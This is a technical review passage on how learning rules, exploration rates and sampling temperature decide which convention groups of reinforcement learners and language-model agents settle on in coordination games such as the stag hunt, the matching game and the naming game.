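Bary Pradelski and Peyton Young designed a related rule that selects only equilibria if the game has at least one in which each agent plays a single action with certainty. The rule adds two moods, hopeful and watchful, which prevent agents from overreacting to a single unusual payoff.

A content agent experiments with probability ε. If the new action pays no more than the remembered payoff, the agent returns to its old action and stays content. If it pays more, the agent adopts it with a probability that rises with the gain. If a content agent's payoff changes when it has not experimented, the agent repeats its action and becomes hopeful if the payoff rose or watchful if it fell. If the payoff is back to normal in the next round, the agent is content again. If a hopeful agent's payoff is still high, that payoff becomes its new standard. If a watchful agent's payoff is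 still low, the agent becomes discontent. It then acts at random and is more likely to settle when the payoff is high.

Suppose two content hunters hunt stag and one tries hare. The experimenter gets 2 instead of 3 and goes back to stag. Its partner gets nothing for one round and becomes watchful, but is content again once it gets 3. The partner becomes discontent only if the first hunter tries hare twice in a row, which has a probability of about ε². Two experiments can also disrupt a pair that hunts hare. If one hunter tries stag twice in a row, the other gets 2 both times, comes to expect it, and becomes discontent when its payoff falls back to 1.5. In either case, the discontent hunter's random choices can make its partner discontent too, and the pair is more likely to settle on stag than on hare.

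Outcomes that are not equilibria are easier to leave than equilibria, because some agent can gain by changing alone and may keep the change after a single experiment. Zhang and colleagues report that, under the same interdependence condition, the rule selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. They also extend both rules to tasks with several steps.

Agents can experiment much more often under this rule, because the rate is ε regardless of their number. But the rule favours the best equilibrium less strongly. Pradelski and Young require the exponent in each agent's probability of settling to be less than 1/(2n), where n is the number of agents, so the exponents for the whole group add up to less than 1/2. Apart from constant factors, the best equilibrium can therefore outweigh another by at most a factor of 1/√ε, which is 10 when ε is 0.01.

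### Learning with aspirations

Both rules assume that an agent can tell whether its payoff has changed, which is difficult if payoffs fluctuate for other reasons. Reinforcement learners handle such fluctuations better because they average over many rounds. *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (Chasparis, 2017) studies a simple learner that keeps a probability for each action. After each round, it raises the probability of the action it just played by an amount proportional to the payoff. Occasionally it picks an action completely at random.

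*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part B* (Chasparis, 2025) adds an aspiration level, a slowly updated average of the agent's past payoffs. A payoff at or above this level reinforces an action as before, while a payoff below it reinforces the action much less, but always by at least a small positive amount.

Chasparis simulated both learners in a stag hunt where two stag hunters get 5 each and two hare hunters get 4 each. In a mismatch, the stag hunter gets 1 and the hare hunter 3. Hunting stag is again the better choice only if the other player hunts stag with a probability above 60%. The simple learner mostly hunted hare, while learners with aspirations came to hunt stag nearly all the time in long runs, with or without small fluctuations in their payoffs.

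The difference comes from what happens after a random deviation. Without aspirations, a hunter who strays from stag to hare still gets 3, which reinforces hare strongly. A hunter who strays from hare to stag gets only 1, so stag is easier to leave. With aspirations, both deviations disappoint, because 3 is below the usual 5 and 1 is below the usual 4. Each reinforces the new action by only the minimum amount, so the two conventions are equally hard to leave. Once the hunters are mismatched, moving to stag yields 5 and moving to hare yields 4, so learning favours stag.

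Chasparis proved that as random choices and learning steps become very small, these learners spend nearly all their time at pure equilibria, in which each agent plays one definite action. This holds in any game with positive payoffs where agents can always reach such an equilibrium through a series of individual improvements. The theorem guarantees that the payoff-dominant equilibrium wins only if a series of individual best responses leads to it from every state that is not an equilibrium. Two stag hunters meet this condition, but a group of 11 does not, because if only three of them hunt stag, every best response leads towards hare. Learners in such a group might still settle on stag. Smaller learning steps make the choice of convention more reliable but require longer runs, which Chasparis concedes may be prohibitive for engineering systems.

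### Trying every action

*Fast and Scalable Global Convergence in Single-Optimum Decentralized Coordination Problems* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Rodríguez, 2022) criticises the rule of Marden, Young and Pao for scaling very badly with the number of agents, and proposes one that is much faster but works in fewer games. When an agent revises, it tries each action once, each time with a new random partner, and adopts the action that gave the highest payoff, breaking ties at random. With a small probability ε, it ignores the results and picks any action.

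In the matching game, this rule removes the 40% threshold. Let p be the share playing A. An agent's trial of A meets another A player with probability p and yields 3, which is more than B can yield, so the agent chooses A. Both trials end in a mismatch with probability p(1 − p), and the agent then chooses A half the time. The probability of choosing A is therefore p + p(1 − p)/2. This is larger than p whenever both actions are in use, so A tends to spread even from a few players. With ε at 0.001, a large population that starts entirely at B needs about 14 revisions per agent for half of it to play A, and about 23 for 99% to do so.

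Izquierdo and colleagues tested a similar game in which the better convention has a payoff of 2 and the worse one 1. Populations of 100 or more that started with 10% of agents at the better convention reached 99% in fewer than 14 revisions per agent, and then spent over 95% of the time at or above that level. With 1,000 agents and 15 possible actions, it took up to 100 revisions. The rule also worked on several kinds of network. It was slowest on a ring, but about as fast as in a well-mixed population when each agent was linked to 5% of the others. These times don't reflect the payoff agents lose by trying inferior actions during every revision.

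Stochastic stability is a misleading test of this rule. A single experiment can start a move from either convention to the other, so both are stochastically stable as noise vanishes. But in the two-action game with 50 agents and ε at 0.001, all agents follow the worse convention only about one part in 70 billion of the time. The vanishing-noise result applies only when experiments are so rare that one experiment is less likely than a long run of chance moves against the general trend.

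The guarantee covers games where agents get the same low payoff whenever they mismatch, and some others, but it does not cover the stag hunt. In that game, trying stag yields 3 if the agent meets a stag hunter and 0 otherwise, while trying hare yields 1.5 or 2. The agent therefore chooses stag exactly when its trial of stag meets a stag hunter. This happens with probability p, the share of stag hunters, so that share stays constant on average, apart from the effect of the added noise. In a large population, the noise slowly pushes the share towards one half, where half of all meetings are mismatches.

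## Exploration rates in reinforcement learning agents

Reinforcement learning agents have to explore, because they learn an action's reward only by trying it. Designers usually control exploration with a single number. In a coordination game, raising this number far enough can make one convention impossible to sustain, and the agents do not return to it when exploration ends. This eliminates the worse convention, B, in the matching game, but the better one, stag, in the stag hunt.

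### Q-learning and quantal response equilibria

A Q-learning agent keeps a score, called a Q-value, for each action. After it takes action i and receives a payoff r, it updates that action's score:

Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + α(r − Qᵢ).

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far one payoff moves the score. Under logit exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, the agent applies the logit rule to its scores. Suppose it scores A at 0 and B at 2. At a noise level of 0.5, it tries A 1.8% of the time. If its partner also plays A in that round, the agent gets a payoff of 3, and with α at 0.1 its score for A rises to 0.3. Its chance of playing A in the next round is then 3.2%.

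When the learning steps are very small and the agent averages many payoffs in each step, good and bad luck cancel out and its behaviour changes smoothly. Kianercy and Galstyan (2012), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, analysed this smooth limit. If two identical agents both play A with probability x, then apart from a change of time scale,

rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × [gain from A − noise level × ln(x/(1 − x))].

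The gain from A is the average payoff of A minus the average payoff of B. In the matching game, this gain is 5x − 2. It pushes the agents towards the action with the higher average payoff, while the logarithm pulls them towards choosing each action half the time. Their behaviour stops changing when the two terms cancel. Each agent is then playing the logit rule against the other's noisy behaviour, so the state is a quantal response equilibrium. At low noise, the matching game has one such equilibrium near each convention and an unstable one in between.

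Kianercy and Galstyan showed that two smooth learners with two actions each always settle at a rest point if both explore. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that any number of agents converge to quantal response equilibria in games with a potential function, even if the agents explore at different rates. Their proof takes the potential and adds each agent's entropy multiplied by its noise level. Entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, is 0 for an agent that always takes the same action and about 0.69 for one that tosses a fair coin between two actions. Learning always raises this total until the agents come to rest.

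### Two routes out of a convention

In most of the escapes described so far, both conventions remain stable and the agents leave one of them through an unlikely run of deviations. A smooth learner never escapes this way, because it averages out random deviations. It leaves a convention only when exploration is high enough that the learning dynamics no longer have a rest point near that convention. Every small learning step then leads away from it.

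If both agents play A with the same probability and do not explore, the potential falls from 2 at B to 1.2 on the way to A, and learning cannot cross this dip. Exploration adds an entropy term to the potential. The term is largest where the agents mix their actions, so it makes the dip shallower. At a noise level of 0.5, the total is 2.02 at the rest point near B and 1.86 at the bottom of the dip. At a noise level of about 0.73, the dip disappears and the total rises all the way from B to A.

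Kianercy and Galstyan give an equation for this critical noise level. In the matching game, a rest point disappears when the noise level equals 5x(1 − x), where x is the probability that each agent plays A. Combining this with the rest-point condition gives an x of about 17.6% and a noise level of about 0.73. At that level, each agent plays A about 98% of the time in the surviving equilibrium. Kreindler and Young's equations give the same critical level for a large well-mixed population, because an agent responding to one partner's average behaviour faces the same choice as an agent responding to a population's average behaviour.

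In the stag hunt, the gain from stag is 2.5x − 1.5, where x is now the probability of hunting stag. This is half the gain from B in the matching game when B has the same probability. The stag equilibrium therefore disappears at a noise level of about 0.36, half the level at which the B equilibrium does, leaving an equilibrium in which each agent hunts hare about 98% of the time.

Kianercy and Galstyan found that in most coordination games only the equilibrium near the risk-dominant convention survives. The exceptions are games where neither convention strictly risk-dominates, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's stag hunt. As noise rises in that game, the two stable rest points move towards each other and merge at a noise level of 0.5, where both agents choose at random. If the noise then falls, chance fluctuations determine which convention the agents reach.

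These critical levels depend on the scale of the payoffs. If every payoff were ten times as large, the matching game's critical level would be 7.3 instead of 0.73. So a designer who does not know what the agents gain or lose by switching cannot tell whether an exploration setting is high enough to remove a convention or low enough to be safe.

### What happens when exploration rises and falls

Suppose two agents start at B in the matching game, or at stag in the stag hunt, and exploration rises slowly and then returns to zero. The rest points give the following path.

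| Stage | Noise, matching game | Chance of A | Average payoff | Noise, stag hunt | Chance of stag | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 100% | 3.00 |
| Rising | 0.4 | 0.7% | 1.97 | 0.2 | 99.3% | 2.97 |
| Rising | 0.7 | 11.7% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 88.3% | 2.57 |
| Peak | 0.8 | 97.3% | 2.84 | 0.4 | 2.7% | 1.47 |
| Falling | 0.7 | 98.5% | 2.91 | 0.35 | 1.5% | 1.49 |
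| Falling | 0.4 | 99.9% | 3.00 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 1.50 |
| End | 0 | 100% | 3.00 | 0 | 0% | 1.50 |

At a noise level of 0.7, the agents in the matching game play A 11.7% of the time when noise is rising and 98.5% of the time when it is falling. The equilibrium near B reappears once the noise falls below 0.73, but by then the agents are near A, which remained a rest point throughout. Predicting what they will do therefore requires knowing how high exploration has been as well as its current rate.

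The stag hunters follow the same path with the opposite effect on their payoffs. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that in such a game, whatever the two agents' exploration rates, every equilibrium has either both hunting stag more than 60% of the time or both hunting it less than 50% of the time. The agents therefore cannot move gradually from one group of equilibria to the other. The equilibria near hare continue all the way up to completely random play, while those near stag disappear above a critical level of exploration. Once the agents have passed that level, reducing exploration leads them to hare, and a second burst of exploration would only bring them back there.

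Leonardos and Piliouras simulated changing exploration rates in a stag hunt with the same payoffs as this report's running example. The agents began close to the convention of hunting stag together. Exploration started low, peaked near the middle of the run and fell to zero. The agents switched to hare around the peak and kept hunting it after exploration ended. Starting with high exploration and reducing it steadily also leads to hare, the risk-dominant convention. The order and timing of exploration matter more when the agents prefer different conventions, as they often do in negotiation.

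With more actions, a period of high exploration can remove the influence of the starting point. Leonardos and Piliouras generated a game with ten actions per agent and a random potential, and started the learners near each of the 100 pairs of actions. Before exploration rose, the learners settled on many different outcomes. At peak exploration they all chose nearly at random, and as exploration fell they all reached the same outcome. That outcome had the highest potential in this game, though not necessarily the highest payoff.

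### Exploration by one agent

Leonardos and Piliouras also found that when two agents' interests are aligned, enough exploration by just one of them leads both to the risk-dominant convention. Suppose one stag hunter explores while its partner almost always plays a best response. The partner keeps hunting stag as long as the explorer does so more than 60% of the time. The explorer gains 1 by hunting stag with this partner, so its chance of doing so falls to 60% at a noise level of about 2.5. Above that level, the partner switches to hare, the explorer's chance of hunting stag drops to about 35%, and both hunt hare once exploration ends.

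This takes about seven times as much noise as when both agents explore. In the matching game, one explorer can also move a pair from B to A, but it needs a noise level of about 4.9. A single agent with a badly chosen exploration setting can ruin a good convention for a pair. In a group of 11 where each agent responds to the average behaviour of the others, one explorer makes up a tenth of what each of the others sees, too little to change their best response.

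### How much exploration can gain or lose

The theorem that exploration can multiply or divide payoffs by any factor follows from these changes of convention. Suppose the stag hunt instead pays two stag hunters 150 each, and pays a hare hunter 149 when the other hunts stag. A hunter who leaves stag still loses 1, and one who leaves hare still loses 1.5, so the critical noise level is still 0.36. But a temporary rise in exploration now cuts each hunter's payoff from 150 to 1.5. In a matching game where A pays 200 and B pays 2, the same kind of rise multiplies payoffs by 100. Larger payoffs can make the factor as large as one likes. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that this can happen from a range of starting points, even if only one agent explores.

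Regret, a common measure of learning, would not reveal the loss, because it can be low even when agents have not found the better convention. It is the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned from the best single choice in hindsight, given what the others did. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that the smooth learner's total regret stays below a fixed bound if one counts exploration itself as having some value. But two agents who settle at B have no regret, since neither could have earned more by playing A while the other played B.

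### Learners that never stop exploring

Many Q-learners use a simpler rule called epsilon-greedy exploration. They take the action with the highest score but choose at random in a fixed share of rounds. In the matching game, convention B stops being a rest point only if agents act randomly more than 80% of the time. At ordinary exploration rates, these learners change convention only when fluctuations in their payoffs change which action has the highest score.

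*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) studies this process in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate. If the players remember the previous round, cooperation can be an equilibrium too. One way to sustain it is "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy in which players cooperate after they both made the same choice and defect after they made different ones. The learners then face a coordination problem between this strategy and permanent defection.

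Meylahn and Schäfer kept exploration and learning rates constant, so the learners never stopped moving between pairs of strategies. They therefore asked what share of the time the learners cooperated, and predicted it by comparing the gap between the two actions' scores at each equilibrium, because a fluctuation is less likely to reverse a larger gap.

This example compares the stability of cooperation and defection, ignoring the small effect of exploration on the scores. Each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Payoffs in the next round count for 90% as much as payoffs now. If both players use win-stay, lose-shift, a player who defects once from mutual cooperation gains 1 immediately. In the next round both defect and get 1 instead of 3, a discounted loss of 1.8, so the net loss is 0.8. A player who cooperates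 once against permanent defection loses 1. Defection is therefore more stable, because a player loses more by leaving it. If mutual cooperation gave each player 3.5, the net loss from leaving it would be 1.75, and cooperation would be more stable.

In extensive simulations, Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary separated the cooperative cases from the others well, scoring 0.85 to 0.95 out of 1 on a classification measure. The boundary is a heuristic, and they conjecture but do not prove that the shares of time settle to a unique long-run distribution. They are mainly concerned with pricing software, where cooperation means keeping prices high, so a stable cooperative convention helps sellers and harms their customers.

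*Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) uses stochastic stability to study Q-learners without memory. As these agents stop experimenting, after exploring enough, whether they learn to cooperate or defect depends on a formula relating the learning rate to the payoffs. Cooperation is surprising here because mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium without memory. In Kianercy and Galstyan's smooth version of Q-learning, the prisoner's dilemma they use as an example has only one rest point at any positive noise level, and it approaches mutual defection as noise vanishes. Their version assumes vanishingly small learning steps, so it leaves out the learning rate on which Dolgopolov's result depends.

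*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) reports that simulated Q-learners cooperated under narrower conditions than stochastic stability implies. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that Q-learners tended to cooperate less than people in the repeated game, particularly when cooperation was risky. As in the stag hunt, the better outcome is hard to reach when an agent that tries it alone gets a low payoff.

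### Choosing conventions in tasks with several steps

In most reinforcement learning tasks, an action also affects what the agents can do later. Zhang and colleagues therefore have their agents apply log-linear learning, or another rule such as the content/discontent rule, to estimates of long-term reward. In this actor-critic method, the critic makes an estimate for each combination of the agents' actions in each situation, and the actor applies the rule.

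The proof works backwards from the last step, where the payoffs are fixed and the known results for one-step games apply directly. As the agents repeat the task, the critic's average of what they earn at the last step approaches a fixed value. The step before it therefore becomes more like a game with fixed payoffs, and the same results apply there in the long run. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first. Zhang and colleagues proved in this way that each rule selects the same kind of outcome as in a one-step game. Any condition on the game, such as having a potential function, must hold at every step and in every situation.

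One test of the method used a two-stage stag hunt. Two hunters who both choose stag in both stages get 3.75 each, while two who choose hare get 1 each. In 100 runs of 10,000 updates, learners using log-linear rules with slowly falling noise moved towards hare, and those using the content/discontent rule moved towards stag. The critic worked the same way in both cases, so the actor's rule determined which convention the learners reached.

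Like other results on stochastic stability, the guarantee holds only in the limit, as the number of updates goes to infinity and the mistake rate goes to zero. Zhang and colleagues leave open how quickly the agents learn and how much experience they need, and say the version that learns purely from experience is still too inefficient for practical use. At any positive mistake rate, errors in later steps also lower the estimated value of coordinating earlier. If each hunter errs 5% of the time in the second stage, the two complete only about 90% of the stag hunts they begin.

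The method also requires each agent to observe the others' actions and to store a value for every combination of actions. With two actions each, 11 agents have 2,048 combinations in every situation, and 20 agents have more than a million. Many decentralised learners avoid this by tracking only the average value of their own actions, but theoretical results for those learners usually do not establish which equilibrium they will reach.

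### Entropy in teams of language models

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, apply quantal response equilibrium to teams of language models. They argue that such teams are often unstable because nothing determines how the agents should work together. One agent may divide a problem into parts while another expects to debate complete answers. They propose rewarding each agent for the entropy of its choices as well as for results. An agent that maximises its payoff plus a noise level times this entropy follows the logit rule exactly, so a large enough entropy reward can leave the team with only one equilibrium.

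In one example game, agents receive 1 each for matching on one action, 0.7 each for matching on the other and nothing for a mismatch. The game has three equilibria at low noise and only one above a noise level of about 0.261. Just above that level, the agents choose the better action about 98% of the time and receive about 0.95 on average. More noise only makes their choices more random and lowers their average payoff.

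For larger problems, Xie and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique if the lowest noise level exceeds a measure of how strongly the agents' choices affect one another's incentives. Under some further conditions, learning approaches this equilibrium quickly and total regret stays bounded. Regret here means the shortfall compared with the unique equilibrium, which need not be the best convention. In the running stag hunt, noise above 0.36 also leaves a unique equilibrium, in which the agents nearly always hunt hare. They could approach it quickly and have bounded regret while earning half what they would by hunting stag. The illustrative game does not raise this problem, because its better convention is also risk-dominant.

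In the standard set-up of DICE, a coordinator sends a short strategy message to three agents and combines their answers. One version, DICE-PC, leaves the language models unchanged and learns which settings to run them with, such as how randomly they pick words and whether they may use tools. It chooses among these by the logit rule. The other version, DICE-FT, trains the models themselves, with an entropy reward for each word fragment they produce.

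On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, DICE-PC scored 4.3 percentage points higher on average than comparable methods that leave the models unchanged, and DICE-FT scored 8.5 points higher than comparable training methods. Part of DICE-PC's advantage came from trying each problem eight times and selecting the best result. A further comparison separates these effects:

| Method | Average score on the six benchmarks |
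|---|---|
| One model, one attempt | 76.4% |
| Three agents with fixed settings, one attempt | 78.5% |
| DICE-PC, one attempt | 79.8% |
| DICE-PC, best of eight attempts | 81.2% |

Learned coordination added 1.3 points over fixed settings. This gain does not isolate the effect of entropy, since the learned settings may suit the problems better. In CollabEscape, a cooperative game, DICE-FT with three small models succeeded 80% of the time and took 3.9 turns on average, compared with 70% and 4.8 turns for debating agents of the same size.

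The most direct evidence on equilibrium selection comes from a text version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. Xie and colleagues estimated that the noise level became high enough for a unique equilibrium after about 20 rounds of training and stayed high enough from then on. Learners with the entropy reward kept improving, while those without it levelled off and switched back and forth between ways of playing.

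Checking this condition in the large reasoning and planning benchmarks would have taken too much computation, so Xie and colleagues instead monitored how far the agents' behaviour drifted during training. They say this cannot establish that the equilibrium is unique. They used noise levels of 0.01 and 0.1, at which their illustrative game would still have two stable conventions. Other tasks have different critical levels, so the entropy reward may have left only one convention in these benchmarks, or it may have improved the scores in some other way.

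## Sampling temperature in groups of language models

A designer can raise a language model's sampling temperature at any time, whereas an entropy reward only takes effect through training. Temperature appears in the same kind of formula as the noise level in the logit rule, but it scales the scores a model gives to words, which may not track payoffs. Raising it therefore may not add the kind of noise that moves a group between conventions. In experiments, higher temperature slowed agreement in some groups and made no difference in others.

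### Token scores and payoffs

Before drawing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, and a higher score makes a token more likely. When the model chooses among a few permitted words, the probability of word i is proportional to exp(wᵢ/T), where wᵢ is the word's score and T is the temperature (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*). The logit rule has the same form, with payoffs in place of scores.

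The effect of temperature depends on the gap between the scores. Suppose 11 agents in the matching game have always matched on B, and all revise at the same time. The table shows how often each agent would pick A, and the average wait until five or more pick A at once, which is enough to pass the 40% threshold.

| Score of B minus score of A | Chance of A at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 | Average wait at temperature 2 |
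|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1% | 9% | 24% | 10 periods |
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 7.6% | 1,300 periods |
| 10 | 0.0000002% | 0.005% | 0.7% | 170 million periods |

With a gap of 2.3, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 shortens the wait from about 23 million periods to 10. With a gap of 10, the group stays at B practically forever at any of these temperatures. Even higher temperatures may be unusable because they also make irrelevant tokens more likely. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, ran models at the highest and lowest temperatures each one permits. They excluded three models that produced unintelligible text at extreme settings and two that did not allow such settings. Some software also discards unlikely tokens before sampling, which can reduce the chance of A to zero.

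Larger payoffs make mistakes rarer under the logit rule, but a model's scores come from its training and its prompt, and they may hardly change if the prompt lists payoffs of 30 and 20 instead of 3 and 2. Even if scores did rise in proportion to payoffs, the temperature needed to escape convention B would differ between models. In a large well-mixed population playing the matching game, B disappears at a noise level of about 0.73. An agent that leaves B gives up a payoff of 2, so a model with a score gap of 2 would reach this level at a temperature of 0.73, while a model with a gap of 10 would need a temperature of about 3.7.

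The formula also describes only a single draw. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and the chance of each answer no longer depends on just one pair of scores. Flint and colleagues avoided this by having the models answer before explaining.

### Copies of the same model

Copies of one model given the same prompt have the same scores. They still sample independently, so the waiting times in the table apply to them, but they share any preference for a particular word. Such a preference makes mistakes more common in one convention than in the other, which is the situation Bergin and Lipman analysed.

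For example, a model might score whichever word its partners use five points above the other, but also have a built-in preference that adds two points to B. The gap is then 7 for an agent leaving B and 3 for an agent leaving A. At a temperature of 1, and with the thresholds unchanged, the 11 agents would leave A about 500,000 times as readily as B, so the noise would favour the worse convention because of its name.

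At a temperature of zero, copies with identical prompts all give the same answer. Ballestero and colleagues point out that such agents always succeed when they have to match and always fail when they have to differ. Chance can never move them out of a convention, but a new sentence in everyone's prompt could move them all from B to A at once, much as a shared signal would. This works only if the rest of their prompts, including records of past rounds, are the same or lead to the same answer.

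### Do models follow the logit rule?

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies of a small model on a square grid where each agent had four neighbours. One randomly chosen agent at a time saw its neighbours' answers, yes or no, and chose its own. De Nobili tested three models at temperatures from 0.05 to about 3.2 and summarised their choices with a logit formula:

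ln(chance of yes ÷ chance of no) = 2(h + Jk).

Here k is the number of neighbours that answer yes minus the number that answer no. J measures how strongly an agent follows its neighbours, and h measures its preference for yes regardless of their answers.

In all three models, the bias towards one answer (h) was much larger than the influence of neighbours (J). Llama 3.1 followed its neighbours most strongly at the lowest temperature, where J was about 0.35 and h about 2.8. By the formula, an agent with these values would still answer yes 94% of the time if all four neighbours answered no. A group of such agents has only one convention, so it has no inefficient convention to escape from. In Phi-4-mini, h fell from about 2.7 to nearly zero by a temperature of 0.3, while J was close to zero at every temperature. Raising the temperature removed almost all of this bias, but the agents still answered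 almost independently of one another.

Mistral's agents agreed almost completely at every temperature, including 3.2. This is hard to reconcile with a simple draw between two tokens, in which h would be proportional to 1/T. Since h was about 1.3 at a temperature of 0.4, it should have fallen to about 0.16 at 3.2, and the agents should have said yes a little under 60% of the time. A filter that discards unlikely tokens could produce this result.

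These agents had no reason to match each other, because the prompt gave no payoffs and only asked each agent which state it would like to have. A low J is therefore weak evidence of how the models would behave in a coordination game. The fit also assumes the logit form, so it measures bias but does not strictly test the rule.

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026), pairs of agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash each chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. A logit rule with payoffs based on partners' recent choices, as in fictitious play, fitted the agents' choices best, while a rule based on the agent's own past rewards fitted less well. Because every letter earned the same points and the payoffs never changed, the experiment could not show whether mistakes become rarer when they lose more points. The agents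 ran at the default temperature.

Low temperature does not guarantee predictable play either. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025), Mixtral played a repeated prisoner's dilemma at a temperature of 0.1. Its rate of defection rose with its opponent's along a roughly logistic curve. But against opponents that never defected, it defected more than 60% of the time in some games and almost never in others. An early choice stays in the record of the game and may influence later ones, so a little randomness at the start could have a lasting effect.

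The long-run weights of exp(β × potential) also require detailed balance, meaning that the group moves between any two states equally often in each direction. Language models need not satisfy this condition, and De Nobili reports signs that some do not settle into an equilibrium that does. In that case, the state with the highest potential might not be the most likely in the long run. Young's rooted trees could still identify the most likely state, but they would require the probabilities of moving between states rather than the payoffs alone.

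### Temperature in the naming game

The naming game models how a population comes to share a word for something. Each agent keeps a list of words. At each step, one agent picks a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty, and says it to another agent. If the listener already has the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it to its list. After many steps, the whole population is left with a single word.

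In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) let a language model make the listener's decision. They showed the model the listener's words and asked whether to add the new one. If the answer was yes, both agents kept only that word; otherwise the listener added it to its words if it was not already there. The researchers tested three models in groups of 50 to 150 agents at temperatures from 0.05 to 2.

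A listener says yes to a word it already has with probability π, and to a word it lacks with probability φ. In the standard game, π is 1 and φ is 0. A mistaken no changes nothing and only delays agreement. A mistaken yes makes the listener replace all its words with one it did not know. This usually interferes with the emerging agreement, but late in a run it can break a deadlock between the last few words.

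De Nobili and colleagues showed that, in a large population choosing between two words, the word that is ahead tends to gain if

3π − 2φ − 1 > 0.

This condition comes from meetings between an agent that has only A and an agent that has both words. Other meetings either leave A's lead over B unchanged on average or are the mirror image of these. If the agent with only A speaks, the other drops B with probability π. If the agent with both words speaks, it says A half the time, dropping B if the listener accepts, and says B the other half. When it says B, the listener no longer has only A, and with probability φ both agents end up with only B.

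On average across these possibilities, counting one meeting with each agent as speaker, the number of agents with only A changes by π + π/2 − 1/2 and the number with only B rises by φ. A's lead therefore changes by (3π − 2φ − 1)/2. For agreement to develop, π must be above 1/3 if listeners never accept unknown words, and above 2/3 if they accept half of them.

The three models responded to temperature differently:

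| Model | Yes to a word it has | Yes to a word it lacks | Time to agree as temperature rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About 100% at 0.05, 55% at 2 | Up to 50% early in runs at 2, then falling | About four times as long at 2 as at the lowest setting |
| Mistral | About 100% at every temperature | 15% at most, soon falling to zero | No measurable change |
| Phi-3 | About 75% at 0.05, 30% at 2 | Near zero, rising to 3–5% at 2 | Mixed evidence |

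Higher temperature increased both kinds of mistake in Llama. With rates of 55% and 50%, the left side of the condition is −0.35, so the leading word's advantage tends to shrink at first. The group agreed only after the mistaken yeses became rarer. Higher temperature also increased the effect of group size. Over the range tested, tripling the number of agents multiplied Llama's time to agree by about 4 at low temperature and by about 9 at a temperature of 2.

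The only sign that a higher temperature can free a stalled group comes from Phi-3. At a temperature of 0.05, the 150 agents accumulated more than 30 words each and did not agree within 175,000 steps. At a temperature of 2, their lists peaked at fewer than four words and shrank to about one within roughly 10,000 steps. De Nobili and colleagues explain that the agents at the lower temperature had far more words to eliminate, and suggest that an occasional mistaken yes may have helped those at the higher temperature out of late deadlocks.

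In the same study, however, the fitted trend for Phi-3 across all group sizes is towards slower agreement at higher temperatures, but the uncertainty is wide. The paper also states that every model always reached agreement, which conflicts with the stalled runs. At a temperature of 2, Phi-3's rates do not quite meet the condition for agreement, yet its groups agreed. De Nobili and colleagues attribute this to the groups' small size, since the condition is exact only for an infinite population.

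The wording of the prompt may have affected all these rates. A listener that takes the question literally should say no when asked whether to add a word already on its list, but the game counts that answer as a mistake. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that other wordings could change the rates, but they did not test any.

The main limitation for studying inefficient conventions is that all the names were equally good. The experiment measured how quickly a group reaches agreement, not whether it leaves a worse convention for a better one. Once every agent has the same single word, the agreement is permanent at every temperature, because speakers have no other word to say and neither a yes nor a no changes anyone's list. The game therefore cannot show whether a group would escape a bad convention or how noise affects a good one.

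### Matching, differing and adjusting

When copies of a model have one chance to give the same answer, randomness can only lower their chance of success. If two copies each say Paris 80% of the time and Rome 20%, they match 68% of the time. If a higher temperature changes these shares to 60% and 40%, they match only 52% of the time. When they have to give different answers, the same change raises their success rate from 32% to 48%.

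Ballestero and colleagues found this trade-off in an experiment with 16 models and 301 people. Participants named an item from an open category, such as cities, colours or letters, under one of three sets of instructions. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Average over all pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
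| Match the other participant | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the other participant | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Ten of the models could run at both extremes of temperature. At the highest setting, copies of a model gave the same answer less often under all three instructions, so they did better at differing and worse at matching. The lowest setting had the opposite effect. Even at these extremes, the models were still better than people at matching and worse at differing.

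Telling a model to randomise is another way to add noise. When Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 valid answers and choose one at random, copies agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% when the same models were just trying to differ. Their choices were still not perfectly random, but the instruction acted on the answer itself and did not depend on temperature.

The models could also shift to the same answer together without added randomness. When asked for any positive number, they answered 1 5.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% when they had to match each other. Agents stuck at B might make a similar joint shift if they knew from their prompts that A had a higher payoff. The experiment did not test this, because the participants had no history of matching on something else and every match was worth the same.

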